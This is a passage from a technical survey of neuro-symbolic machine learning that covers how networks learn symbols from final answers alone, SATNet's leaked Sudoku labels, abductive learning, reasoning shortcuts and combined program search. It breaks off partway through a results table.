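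Deep Symbolic Learning also learned parity from the final answer alone, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' network couldn't do for more than two images. It trained on sequences of four images of 0s and 1s and was right on 98.7% of sequences of 20. But its designers had already specified that a single table combines each new image with the result so far. That table has four entries with two options each, so there are only 16 tables to choose from.

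Reading errors again limit accuracy on long inputs. For sums of long numbers, the system learned the tables for digits and carries perfectly, but its network read only 98.5% of digits correctly. Two 15-digit numbers contain 30 digits, so the chance of reading them all correctly is about 0.985³⁰, or 64%, which is close to the measured accuracy of 64.1% on these sums. For 1,000-digit numbers, no sum was completely correct, although 96.5% of the output digits were.

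### SATNet and the leaked labels

A visual Sudoku puzzle gives its clues as images of handwritten digits. The learner sees puzzles with their solutions and has to work out both the rules and which digit each image shows. SATNet, a system from 2019, appeared to do both. It contains a differentiable version of a solver that tries to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible, and it learns the conditions by gradient descent. After training on 9,000 puzzles, it reportedly solved 63.2% of new ones, and the paper received an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine learning conference.

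Chang, Flokas and colleagues found that the digit labels had leaked into training (*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, 2023, first appeared in 2020). The solver layer copies the clue cells to its output, and the loss compared all 81 output cells with the solution. If the top-left clue is an image of a 5, the solution also has a 5 in that cell, so the loss there is an ordinary classification loss with 5 as the label. With an average of 36.2 clues per puzzle, the training set contained about 326,000 such labels.

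Chang and colleagues then excluded the clue cells from the loss. Accuracy fell to 0% on visual Sudoku, where SATNet has to learn the rules and the digits together, and the image network never classified digits better than chance. When the clues were ordinary numbers, SATNet only had to learn the rules, and it solved 97.6% of puzzles with or without the change.

Even with the leak, eight of ten random starts failed completely. In the two that succeeded, the network first learned to classify digits from the leaked labels, and then the solver layer learned Sudoku. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, traced this instability to a programming error and to the way the loss reached the network. Their corrected version solved 66.5% of puzzles with the leaked labels and still 0% without them.

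They also made the first repair that worked without clue labels. A separate network, InfoGAN, sorts the digit images into nine groups by appearance, with about 95% accuracy, but doesn't identify which digit each group represents. SATNet then trains with a special loss that accepts any consistent renaming of the digits. It fills in only 22% of cells correctly, but that is enough to match each group to its digit. With the matching fixed, SATNet trains normally and solves 64.8% of puzzles. The repair stops working when fewer than about 88% of the images are in the right group, and four of ten InfoGAN runs fell short of that. It also requires knowing the number of symbols in advance.

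Visual Sudoku without clue labels still provides far more supervision than the sum of a digit grid. About 45 cells of each solution remain labelled, and the clue positions change from puzzle to puzzle. In principle, a learner could find all the rules from the labelled cells alone, then use them to infer what the clue images show. For example, if every cell in a row is labelled except one clue, and no label is a 4, the clue must be a 4.

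### Testing a claim of weak supervision

SATNet's training data did consist of images and finished grids, so it was easy to miss that the grids repeated the intermediate states. Anyone checking a claim of learning without intermediate labels should trace every value that enters the loss, hide those that reveal an intermediate state, and train again from scratch, as Chang and colleagues did. Pretrained parts should be checked too, because a network trained on labelled images has already learned from those labels.

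Chang and colleagues also propose a small test for any differentiable solver. The system receives one digit image and must turn on one of ten outputs, while the solver learns a fixed one-to-one matching between digits and outputs. An ordinary classifier gets about 99% right, so a joint system should too. Some versions of SATNet did no better than chance. Giving the solver more internal variables could make training fail completely, and the image network had to learn more slowly than the solver. With the right settings, SATNet reached 99%.

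A system can score well on the final answers even when its image network has learned the wrong classes. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) describes a test on 4 × 4 Sudoku boards whose symbols are photographs of aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats. The rules are fixed, and the network has to learn which photographs show the same symbol and what each symbol is. When one cell was labelled on every board, all eight runs learned the right classes. When only 20% of the boards had a labelled cell, six of the eight runs satisfied every rule and matched every given label on the training boards but learned the wrong classes. Each of the six had learned the labelled photographs as exceptions and swapped the classes consistently everywhere else. Only a separate check against labelled photographs exposes this error, so reported results should include the image network's accuracy.

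### Guessing symbols that fit a program

Abduction means reasoning from an observation to facts that would explain it. The learner takes a candidate program, finds readings of the images that would make the program's output correct, and retrains the network on the best of them, so no gradient has to pass through the program. Dai and Muggleton's Meta_Abd system (*Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*, 2020) uses abduction to learn programs and networks together.

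Suppose three images show 1, 2 and 3, and the answer is 6. For the first image, the half-trained network gives a 2 probability 0.5 and a 1 probability 0.3. It gives a 2 probability 0.9 for the second image and a 3 probability 0.8 for the third. The most probable reading overall is 2, 2, 3, which adds up to 7. If the program is "add everything", the most probable reading that gives 6 is 1, 2, 3, with probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216. That reading becomes the label for the next round of training, which raises the probability of a 1 in the first image.

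Meta_Abd also has to infer the program. "Multiply everything" fits the reading 1, 2, 3 equally well. "Multiply the last two digits" fits the network's most probable reading, 2, 2, 3, which has probability 0.36, so from this example alone Meta_Abd could choose the wrong program and a wrong reading. It scores each pair of program and reading by multiplying the reading's probability by a factor that favours short programs. The same program also has to explain all the training examples, which makes this kind of mistake less likely.

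Meta_Abd builds a program before choosing readings, which avoids working through the huge number of combinations that the reverse order would require. It builds the program from basic operations such as add, multiply and equals. The program turns each example into equations, here a + b = n and n + c = 6, and a constraint solver lists the digits that satisfy them.

Dai and Muggleton trained their system on 3,000 sequences of two to five images, each showing one digit, with each sequence labelled with the digits' sum or product. In both cases it found a recursive program that combines the first two numbers and repeats until one is left. The network learned to read 95.3% of digits correctly from sums and 97.7% from products. Products worked better because fewer possible readings of the digits fit each product. On sums of 100 digits, which typically total about 450, the system's average error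 was 6.6, compared with more than 420 for the neural networks tested. DeepProbLog was given the correct program for sums but didn't finish training in 72 hours, because its method of expanding recursive programs produced too many cases.

*Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) points out that wrong guesses can reinforce themselves because the network trains on them. Meta_Abd sometimes got stuck this way when learning from sums. One labelled image per digit largely solved the problem. The network then started at only 20–35% accuracy, but its final accuracy rose to 98.1%.

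Meta_Abd first learned what "in order" means from sequences of images that were already sorted. It trained a network to compare two images and invented a rule that applies the network along the list. It then learned to sort images by trying permutations until the result was in order. It sorted 91.8% of five-digit sequences correctly, compared with 88.3% for NeuralSort, a differentiable sorting method with the notion of order built in. The gap was wider on sequences of seven, where Meta_Abd sorted 87.4% correctly and NeuralSort 80.5%.

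### Learning Sudoku without the clue labels

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints*, applied a similar loop to visual Sudoku. Each rule requires a certain number of yes-or-no variables to be true. For example, exactly one of the nine variables "row 3, column c contains a 5" must be true. In each round, the network reads the clues, and the system adjusts the rules to fit those readings and the labelled cells. The system then corrects the readings to fit the rules better and trains the network on the corrected readings.

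Rule learning can collapse if many rules converge on the same one. Li and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that loosely ties each rule to its own random starting point. Without it, the system solved at most 3.9% of puzzles. A second penalty pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 during training. When the weights were instead rounded only at the end, the system solved 0%. With both penalties, the learned rules exactly matched the 324 true ones once duplicates were removed.

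Exact rules helped most when the test puzzles differed from the training puzzles. The recurrent transformer from *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) learns visual Sudoku without clue labels but does not produce explicit rules. Li and colleagues compared the systems on SATNet's puzzles, which have 31 to 42 clues, and on a harder set with 17 to 34. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

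| System | SATNet's puzzles | Harder puzzles | Trained on SATNet's, tested on harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet without leaked labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SATNet with clustering | 75.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Recurrent transformer | 91.0 | 65.8 | 21.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 95.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

In another test, the system had to detect obstacles in street photographs and place them on a 10 × 10 map, with only planned driving routes as labels. On the Kitti dataset, its routes scored 80.2% on a measure of overlap with the correct ones, compared with 84.9% for a network trained on obstacle labels. On the more crowded nuScenes dataset, the scores were 58.8% and 74.6%, and more than half of each system's routes hit an obstacle. The solver is also slow on larger maps, taking over two hours for some 20 × 20 cases.

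*Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) describes E-PLL, a method that trains faster. A network predicts a penalty for every pair of values in every pair of Sudoku cells, and is trained to predict each cell from the others. The simplest version of this training fails because the row rules alone determine every missing cell, so once the network has learned them, it doesn't learn the rules for columns and boxes. E-PLL therefore ignores ten random cells in each prediction. When the clues were ordinary numbers, 100 solved puzzles were enough to learn all 810 pairwise rules of Sudoku, and the system then solved every test puzzle.

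With image clues, a solver fills in the unlabelled clue cells using the current rules, much as in abduction. Training starts with puzzles with only 17 clues, so the solver has little to guess while the rules are still poor. After 3.2 hours, the system solved 92.1–93.4% of the harder puzzles. Li and colleagues' method took 4.7 hours on the same hardware and solved 92.2–94.4%. The paper describes the clue labels as missing, but uses the term "grounded" in the caption of its results, which usually means that the data includes them. Given the problem with SATNet, it is worth checking the published code to see whether the labels were included.

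E-PLL's image network is the weaker part. It read 98.8% of digits correctly, so it read every clue correctly in only about 70% of the puzzles. The solver corrected the errors in another 20% or so, because Sudoku clues constrain one another and a misread digit often contradicts the rules. In a sum, the program can't detect a misread digit, because any digit still gives a possible total.

### Rules about images and video

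The 2026 system of Gao and colleagues learns rules about relations between objects, whereas Sudoku's rules connect cells in a fixed grid. Its inputs include facts such as "the digit in image B comes right after the digit in image A", but no labels for the digits. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the system learns to group the images while it learns the rules.

It found complete rules for "odd", "even", "less than" and "comes before", but not for multiples of 3 and 5, whose rules need at least four and six variables. Two general-purpose models from 2025 received the same images with meaningless names for the relations. GPT-5 found complete rules for all six relations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for only two. The facts that connect the images are much richer supervision than a final answer, so these results are closer to ordinary rule learning than the digit-sum results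 are.

Gao and colleagues also tested their method on pictures of coloured shapes, with 30 training pictures per task. For "contains something red" and "contains a triangle", the best of ten runs classified every test picture correctly. A harder pattern requires two pairs of matching shapes, one pair with the same colour and the other with different colours. The best run reached 75% accuracy on this pattern, compared with 67% for GPT-5. The learned rule included only the pair with different colours, so it accepted some pictures it should have rejected.

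Dubrovin and colleagues used their XLOG engine on CAVIAR, a set of surveillance videos, to learn rules for when an event involving two people begins and ends. Such rules usually rely on a relation called "close", defined by a distance that an expert picks. In this work, a small network learns what counts as close only from how well the rules perform. Its input is people's coordinates, which a tracker has already extracted, so it doesn't have to find people in the video.

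A language model can also propose the rules. In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), a model that handles both images and text is given a few labelled Sudoku boards and proposes a rule, a differentiable logic network measures how well the rule fits, and the model revises it. The system recovered valid Sudoku rules with three sets of handwritten characters. The rules of Sudoku were very likely in the model's training data, though, so an invented puzzle would better test whether it can discover rules from images.

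## Right answers from wrong intermediate states

On the Sudoku boards made of aeroplane, car, bird and cat photographs, most runs with few labelled cells satisfied every rule even though the network had learned the wrong classes. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, a wrong interpretation of the intermediate symbols that still gives the right final outputs. Several interpretations of the images can fit the same outputs, just as several programs can fit the same few examples. Longer training doesn't remove a shortcut, because its loss is already as low as that of the correct interpretation.

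### Small cases

Let f(a) be the symbol that a network assigns to an image of the digit a. The network is correct if f(a) = a for every digit.

Suppose the program is XOR, which outputs 1 if two bits differ. A network that swaps 0 and 1 reads the pair (0, 1) as (1, 0) and the pair (0, 0) as (1, 1). The swap doesn't change the output for any of the four pairs, so no number of input-output examples can reveal it.

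Addition, by contrast, has no shortcut if the training data contain every pair of digits, including pairs of the same digit. The network must then satisfy f(a) + f(b) = a + b for all a and b. When b = a, this becomes 2f(a) = 2a, so f(a) = a.

If the data contain only the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2), a shortcut reappears. The network can read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, and 2 as 1.

| Images | Correct reading | Shortcut | Sum |
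|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |

One more example, (0, 0) → 0, would force f(0) = 0 and so fix the other two digits.

In all these cases, the network reads each image separately. If it receives both images at once, it can also report their values in the wrong order, which never changes the sum.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains that the loss depends only on the total probability of all the readings that give the right output, however the network divides that probability among them.

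Shortcuts become dangerous when another program reuses the symbols. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a vehicle that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights always produces the right action. But if an ambulance uses the same network with a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are people in the road.

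### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues also showed how to count the shortcuts that a program and a dataset allow. Let g be the true symbols in an example, β the program, and α a reading that turns true symbols into reported ones. The number of shortcuts is

(number of readings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data) − 1,

where the 1 is the correct reading. The formula assumes that each image shows its symbols unambiguously, that the symbols determine the output, and that the network can learn any of the readings counted.

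*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) works through the XOR of two bits, each shown as an image. If the network sees both images at once, it can read each of the four pairs of bits as any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. To keep the output right, it must read (0, 0) and (1, 1) each as (0, 0) or (1, 1), and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each as (0, 1) or (1, 0). That leaves 2⁴ = 16 readings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network reads each bit separately, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1.

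If M combinations of symbols give the same output, a network that processes all the symbols in a combination together can map each combination to any of the M and still produce the right output, so there are M^M possible mappings. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so this sum alone multiplies the number of possible mappings by 10¹⁰.

The formula counts only definite readings, but a network can also split its probability among several. For systems that compute exact probabilities, such as DeepProbLog, every reading with the lowest possible loss is a mixture of definite ones, under the same assumptions. So if the count is zero, there are no mixed shortcuts either.

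Software can count the readings before any training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) expresses the readings as solutions of a logical formula and estimates their number, assuming that the network reads each object separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead checks whether the correct reading is the only one. Both methods require information about which combinations of symbols occur in the data, which a user without symbol labels may not have.

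### When final labels are enough

A count of zero means that only the correct reading has the lowest loss, but it doesn't measure how much data a learner needs. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) answered that question in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* for a known program that takes M images, all read by the same network. Their condition concerns only inputs that show the same symbol M times, and requires different symbols to give different outputs.

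Addition and multiplication meet the condition because M copies of a digit y add up to My and multiply to yᴹ, and both results are different for each digit. The XOR of two bits doesn't meet it because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0, but the XOR of three bits does, since three 0s give 0 and three 1s give 1.

To see why the condition is enough, let p be the probability that a random image shows the digit a and the network reads it as b. The images are independent, so with probability pᴹ all M of them show a and the network reads them all as b. The condition guarantees that the output is then wrong. A low output error therefore forces every such p to be low. Adding up the 90 possible confusions between ten digits gives, for two images,

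digit error ≤ √(90 × output error).

An output error of 0.01% thus limits the digit error to about 9.5%. The limit is much tighter for sums, because misreading exactly one of the two digits always changes the sum. If the digit error is q, this happens with probability 2q(1 − q), so the same output error implies a digit error of about 0.005%. This isn't true of products, because misreading one digit has no effect if the other is 0. In the general case, the number of examples needed for a digit error of ε grows roughly as 1/εᴹ, while for sums it grows roughly as 1/ε.

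The condition is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution of images. If the data contained only images of one symbol, and the program gave the same output for a second symbol, the network could misread every image as the second symbol and still get every output right.

The guarantee assumes that the images are independent draws from one distribution, which rules out the dataset with only (0, 1) and (0, 2), where no pair repeats a digit. The network must be able to fit the data perfectly but have limited complexity, and training must find a perfect fit. Gradient descent sometimes fails to find one, as in the runs of Logic Tensor Networks that got stuck on digit sums.

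If more than one reading fits, more data of the same kind can't show which is correct. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* proves this for any task with a finite set of symbol combinations, each with some minimum probability of appearing.

Even without shortcuts, some symbols can be harder to learn than others. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues gives the example of a program that returns the larger of two digits. An output of 0 identifies both digits, but if the digits are random, only 1% of pairs produce it, while 19% produce a 9. The network then learns to recognise 9s more easily than 0s.

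### When the program is learned too

A learner that also has to find the program can rename the symbols, as Deep Symbolic Learning did with its addition table. Given a correct network and a correct program p, any permutation π of the digits yields another solution, in which the network reports π(a) instead of a and the program is

p′(c₁, c₂) = p(π⁻¹(c₁), π⁻¹(c₂)).

Input-output data cannot distinguish between the 10! = 3,628,800 permutations of the symbols for ten digits unless some of the operations are given, like the built-in ADD of Neural TerpreT.

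A renaming does little harm because a few labelled images are enough to reverse it. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts renamed solutions as correct. It calls any other wrong combination of symbols and program a "joint reasoning shortcut".

The main example is a program that outputs whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain all pairs except those with an even digit followed by an odd one. A learner can fit these data by reading each digit as 0 if even and 1 if odd, then subtracting the second symbol from the first. Pairs of two even or two odd digits give 0, and an odd digit followed by an even one gives 1. But an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which isn't a valid answer.

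Joint shortcuts can outnumber ordinary ones. In a version of this task with a few small digits, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 shortcuts when the program is given and about 100,000 when the learner has to find it. They also extended the counting theorem. If there are no definite joint shortcuts, every solution with the lowest loss is correct up to renaming, provided that the system can't lower its loss by mixing symbols that lead to different outputs.

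### Measuring the symbols separately

Experiments that score both the symbols and the outputs confirm that a system can get the outputs right and the symbols wrong. The table gives F1 scores in percent from the 2023 and 2025 experiments. DeepProbLog is given the correct program, while Deep Symbolic Learning has to learn it. Deep Symbolic Learning's symbols are scored after renaming them to match the true symbols as closely as possible.

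| Task | System | Outputs | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | DeepProbLog | 98 | 99 |
| Sum of two digits | Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 | 98 |
| Whether the sum is odd | DeepProbLog | 99 | 43 |
| Whether the sum is odd | Deep Symbolic Learning | 94 | 7 |
| Scenes with several objects | DeepProbLog | 99 | 25 |
| Sum, only 16 of 100 pairs in training | DeepProbLog | 85 | 0.1 |
| Driving actions from dashcam images | DeepProbLog | 71 | 39 |

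The first four rows fit the theory well. Sums meet the condition on repeated symbols, but the parity of a sum does not, because any digit added to itself gives an even number. In the row with 16 pairs, half the pairs contain two even digits and half contain two odd digits. The network can exchange the two groups, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both give 12.

Wrong intermediate states lead to wrong answers when the symbols appear in new combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a network with a simple learned program on the odd-sum task with one kind of pair missing. Its output score was 99% on familiar pairs and 1% on the missing kind. Labelling every digit during training raised the score on the missing kind only to 40%, because the learned program was still wrong. Adding examples that showed the program the true digits and the right answer raised it to 97%. Without labels on the images, these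 examples left it at 1%.

The 2024 benchmark suite rsbench collects such tasks so that researchers can compare systems on them. It includes systems of equations over handwritten digits, random logical formulas, patterns of coloured shapes and traffic scenes, most of which come with a generator for unseen combinations. It also tests ordinary neural networks by looking for the symbols in their internal values. Its creators called obtaining good symbols a "far-from-solved" problem for both kinds of system.

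### Remedies without symbol labels

Processing each object separately is often the easiest remedy. Marconato and colleagues tested it in 2023 on the XOR of three bits and on digit sums, with every combination in the training data. For each of three systems, they kept 30 runs that fitted the data almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these runs had learned a shortcut when the network received all the symbols together, but none had when it processed them separately. Both tasks meet the condition of Wang, Tsamoura and Roth. The XOR of two bits doesn't, so the result wouldn't carry over to it. In a street scene, the method also needs a way to locate each object first.

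A reconstruction loss requires a second network to redraw the image from the predicted symbols. In the small addition example, the shortcut labels both 0 and 2 as 1, so the label doesn't determine which digit the second network should draw. Reconstruction doesn't rule out the XOR swap, because the swap loses no information. The second network also needs the handwriting style as input, and the method works only if that input doesn't reveal the digit. Redrawing complex photographs is usually impractical.

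An entropy bonus rewards the network for using all the symbols about equally often. It is easy to add but does not guarantee correct symbols. The next table shows how these remedies affected symbol scores on the task with 16 pairs, where all three systems already process each digit separately. Of these systems, Semantic Loss penalises a network for breaking the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth.

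| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Some symbol labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Labels and reconstruction | 1.9% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Labels and entropy bonus | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

No single remedy solved the problem, and the best combination depended on the system. The remedies help even less when the program is also unknown. On the odd-sum task, Bortolotti and colleagues found that reconstruction, entropy and contrastive learning did not improve the quality of the symbols or the program, even when combined. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give the same symbol to altered copies of an image, did stop the network from merging different digits into one symbol.

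### A few labels or a second task

When the program is known, labelling every combination of symbols would rule out all shortcuts, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of symbols. With fewer labels, a flexible network can learn the labelled images as exceptions, as it did on the Sudoku boards.

The way a system uses its labels can matter more than the number of labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) makes the network classify each image by its similarity to labelled examples. With one labelled example per symbol, DeepProbLog's symbol score rose from 4% to 96% on a task with only even or only odd pairs, and from 25% to 94% on patterns of coloured shapes. The method assumes that images of the same symbol form a distinct cluster in the network's internal values, which is reasonable for digits and simple shapes but less so for concepts such as "the road is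 clear".

On the dashcam task, ordinary symbol labels raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 39% to 61%, while its output score fell from 71% to 68%. Some of the labels were poor, particularly those needed for left turns.

Another option is to train the same network on several programs. In the small example with the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2), the shortcut maps the second pair to (1, 1), which has the correct sum but a product of 1 instead of 0. Training on both sums and products leaves only the correct reading, because sum and product together determine two digits up to their order, and 0 is the only digit the two pairs share. In a similar experiment with a few digit pairs, DeepProbLog's symbol score was 0% when it trained on sums, 38% on products and 99.8% on both.

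Adding a second task requires a second set of output labels, and not every second task rules out wrong intermediate states. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues consider training on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, with an extra label for whether the first digit is larger. A model that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 respectively still gets every label right.

Background knowledge can sometimes replace labels. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes a method that favours likely combinations of symbols without forbidding the others. On a task in which the sum did not reveal the order of the symbols, the method recovered a nearly correct reading in nine of ten runs. But its background knowledge included that order, and the benefit shrank when the researchers removed that information. On a version of the dashcam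 task, the method improved symbol accuracy, although all the methods had similar output accuracy.

### Showing which symbols are uncertain

When several readings of the intermediate steps fit the examples, a system can at least indicate uncertainty about which is right, but ordinary systems rarely do. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports a test in which they got almost no outputs right on new combinations, yet their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 90 percentage points.

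BEARS trains several networks and rewards them for finding different readings that all fit the data. Symbols the networks agree on are probably safe, while disagreement indicates a possible shortcut. For the XOR of two bits, one network might learn the correct reading and another might swap 0 and 1. Averaging their predictions for an image pair showing 1 and 0 gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) half the probability each and (1, 1) none. A single network that predicts each bit independently can't represent this distribution.

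An ensemble does not remove the shortcuts, and training five to ten networks takes correspondingly more computation. But its uncertainty estimates can reduce the number of labels needed. Symbol accuracy improved faster when the symbols for a person to label were selected using BEARS's uncertainty estimates than when they were selected at random or using ordinary DeepProbLog's confidence. A later method, NeSyDM, gets similar or better uncertainty estimates from one network that fills in the symbols step by step.

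### Whether pretrained models solve the problem

A pretrained vision model can supply information that the outputs lack. The XOR data doesn't determine which shape is called 1, but a model trained on captioned images may already have learned this. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) uses such a model to list objects ("cake"), properties ("colourful") and actions ("blow") in a few images. A program search then combines these symbols into a rule that separates the positive images from the negative ones. The vision model names the symbols before the search starts, so the search can't rename them.

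Pretrained models can still give symbols the wrong names. In an overview updated in August 2026, Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to help with basic properties such as colour and shape, but they cite 2025 studies in which vision-language models failed to recognise some basic visual concepts. They also describe language models that wrote both the symbols and the program for a task and reached high accuracy even though the symbols didn't match their names. It is still unknown whether pretrained models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because the existing theory doesn't cover models without a separate program.

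*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) lists pretrained models as one promising way to obtain symbols without manual labels. It also recommends adding rules about how the symbols relate, but notes that several interpretations may satisfy all the rules. If a pretrained network is then trained on final outputs alone, the loss is again the same for every interpretation that fits those outputs.

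## Discrete search for the structure, gradients for the parameters

Neural TerpreT's image networks learned to read handwritten symbols well, but its search for a loop succeeded in only two of 100 runs. This suggests using symbolic search to generate definite program structures and gradient descent to train only the numbers and neural functions inside them. In the simplest version, the interpreter never blends instructions, so there is nothing to discretize at the end, and the search can swap one loop for another in a single step. But each candidate structure needs its own training run, so most of the effort in this field has gone into reducing the number of runs.

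### Typed combinators and a growing library

*HOUDINI* (Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2018) builds programs from neural functions and three combinators, called map, fold and convolution. Map applies a function to every element, fold updates a running result, and convolution computes a new value for each element from the values around it. Map and fold work as in the list programs of Feser and colleagues but also accept graphs. The same combinators describe standard network designs. A recurrent network, for example, is a fold with a neural function inside.

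Every function has a type, which specifies the kind and size of its inputs and outputs. A digit recogniser takes an image, so a program can map it over a list of images but can't apply it to a number. HOUDINI generates only programs whose parts have compatible types and whose overall type matches the task. The table shows how many candidate programs remained for one digit-counting task, where size is the number of functions and combinators in a program.

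| | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without types | 24,182 | 422,619 | 6,474,938 |
| With types | 9 | 51 | 175 |

If each candidate took a minute to train, the 6.5 million programs of size 6 would take about 12 years, and the 175 well-typed ones about three hours.

Valkov and colleagues compared two ways for their system, HOUDINI, to search for programs. One enumerates programs from the shortest up, as the synthesizer λ² does. The other is an evolutionary algorithm that mutates and recombines programs, exchanging only parts of the same type. Both use gradient descent to train each candidate, and HOUDINI keeps the one with the lowest loss on validation data. Enumeration did better overall, and many evolutionary runs timed out without a solution.

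HOUDINI learns tasks in sequence. After each one, it adds the trained neural functions to a library and freezes their weights so later tasks can't overwrite them. The library also keeps untrained versions, so the search can either reuse a function or train a new one. Gaunt and colleagues had to limit each new task to one untrained network because their interpreter blended the networks' outputs. HOUDINI avoids this problem because each candidate program calls specific networks.

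HOUDINI chose well between old and new functions on counting tasks. After learning to recognise two different digits, it had to count how often one of them appeared in a list of images, and it selected the right recogniser. In another sequence, it learned to count digits and then toys. For the toys, it reused the counting part and trained a new image network with only the counts as labels. That network then helped it recognise single toys, which suggests that the network had learned what the toys looked like by training on the counts.

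### Shortest paths over street signs

The hardest HOUDINI task uses a grid of photographs of speed-limit signs. Passing through a cell adds a penalty, which is higher for lower speed limits. The program must output the lowest total penalty for reaching each cell from a given start.

The classic Bellman–Ford algorithm solves this by keeping a cost estimate d(u) for each cell u and repeatedly updating it:

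new d(u) = min( d(u), d(v) + w(v) for each neighbour v ),

where w(v) is the penalty at v. If a cell has an estimate of 12, and a neighbour has an estimate of 5 and a penalty of 4, the new estimate is 9.

In one sequence of tasks, HOUDINI learned to read handwritten digits, then to find shortest paths through grids of digits, and then through grids of street signs. Its best program for the signs applies a new image network to each cell of the grid, then applies a convolution ten times. The convolution uses a function learned on the digit grids, which approximates the Bellman–Ford update. This program had an error of 3.48, compared with 6.91 for a candidate that also reused the digit network to read the signs. The search took about 18 minutes for the digit grids and 22 for the signs.

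The next table compares root-mean-square errors, averaged over repeated runs. The transfer network has a structure modelled on one of HOUDINI's good programs and reuses all the weights from the previous task except those of the output layer.

| Method | Signs, after reading signs | Digits, after reading digits | Signs, after digit grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOUDINI, enumeration | 1.77 | 1.50 | 3.31 |
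| HOUDINI, evolution | 8.32 | 6.67 | 7.88 |
| Transfer network | 1.98 | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| Recurrent network with transfer | 5.58 | 5.00 | 6.05 |

The transfer network did better than HOUDINI on the last task, which best tests the reuse of an algorithm, possibly because HOUDINI had frozen the update function, which therefore couldn't adapt to the new penalties. But the transfer network got its structure from HOUDINI's search, and the recurrent network, which lacked that structure, did much worse.

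The program resembles Bellman–Ford less closely than its structure suggests. Its update step is a network that isn't constrained to compute a minimum. Each convolution moves information only one cell further, so ten of them can't handle a path of more than ten steps. The labels also provide more supervision than a single sum would. They give the lowest total penalty for reaching every cell, and the difference between the totals for two neighbouring cells on a shortest path is the penalty of one sign.

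Types alone may not keep the search manageable as the library grows. *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning* (Valkov, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a probabilistic model to estimate how well a combination of library functions will perform, which takes much less compute than training every combination.

### Networks in place of missing code

HOUDINI has to train complete programs to find out whether a structure is promising. NEAR, the system introduced in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020), can judge a partial program by putting a neural network in each gap and training the result. A sufficiently flexible network can imitate any code that might fill the gap, so the trained program's error should be no higher than that of the best completion.

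NEAR looks for a program with a low total of prediction error and structural cost, where each grammar rule used to build the program adds to the cost. The score of a partial program u is

f(u) = g(u) + h(u),

where g is the cost of the rules used so far and h is the error with networks in the gaps. Suppose each rule costs 0.01. Partial program A has used three rules and has an error of 0.20, so it scores 0.23. Partial program B has used two and has an error of 0.35, so it scores 0.37. A* search, a standard algorithm that always expands the option with the lowest score, continues with A. If A leads to a complete program with a total of 0.30, the search can ignore B, because no completion of B should score below 0.37. One training run has then replaced separate runs for all of B's completions.

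Shah and colleagues tested NEAR on sequences of animal and human movement. The mouse data contain 12,404 training sequences of 100 frames, with 19 numbers per frame for positions, speeds and distances. Experts labelled the behaviour in every frame. The programs combine selected measurements using arithmetic, conditionals, map and fold. A conditional still blends its two branches smoothly during training, but only within a structure that the search has already chosen.

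The table gives F1 scores for detecting when one mouse sniffs another, classifying seven actions of fruit flies, and identifying which basketball player has the ball. It includes results for NEAR with A* and with branch and bound, which explores one option in depth and discards partial programs that score worse than the best complete program found so far.

| Method | Mice | Flies | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
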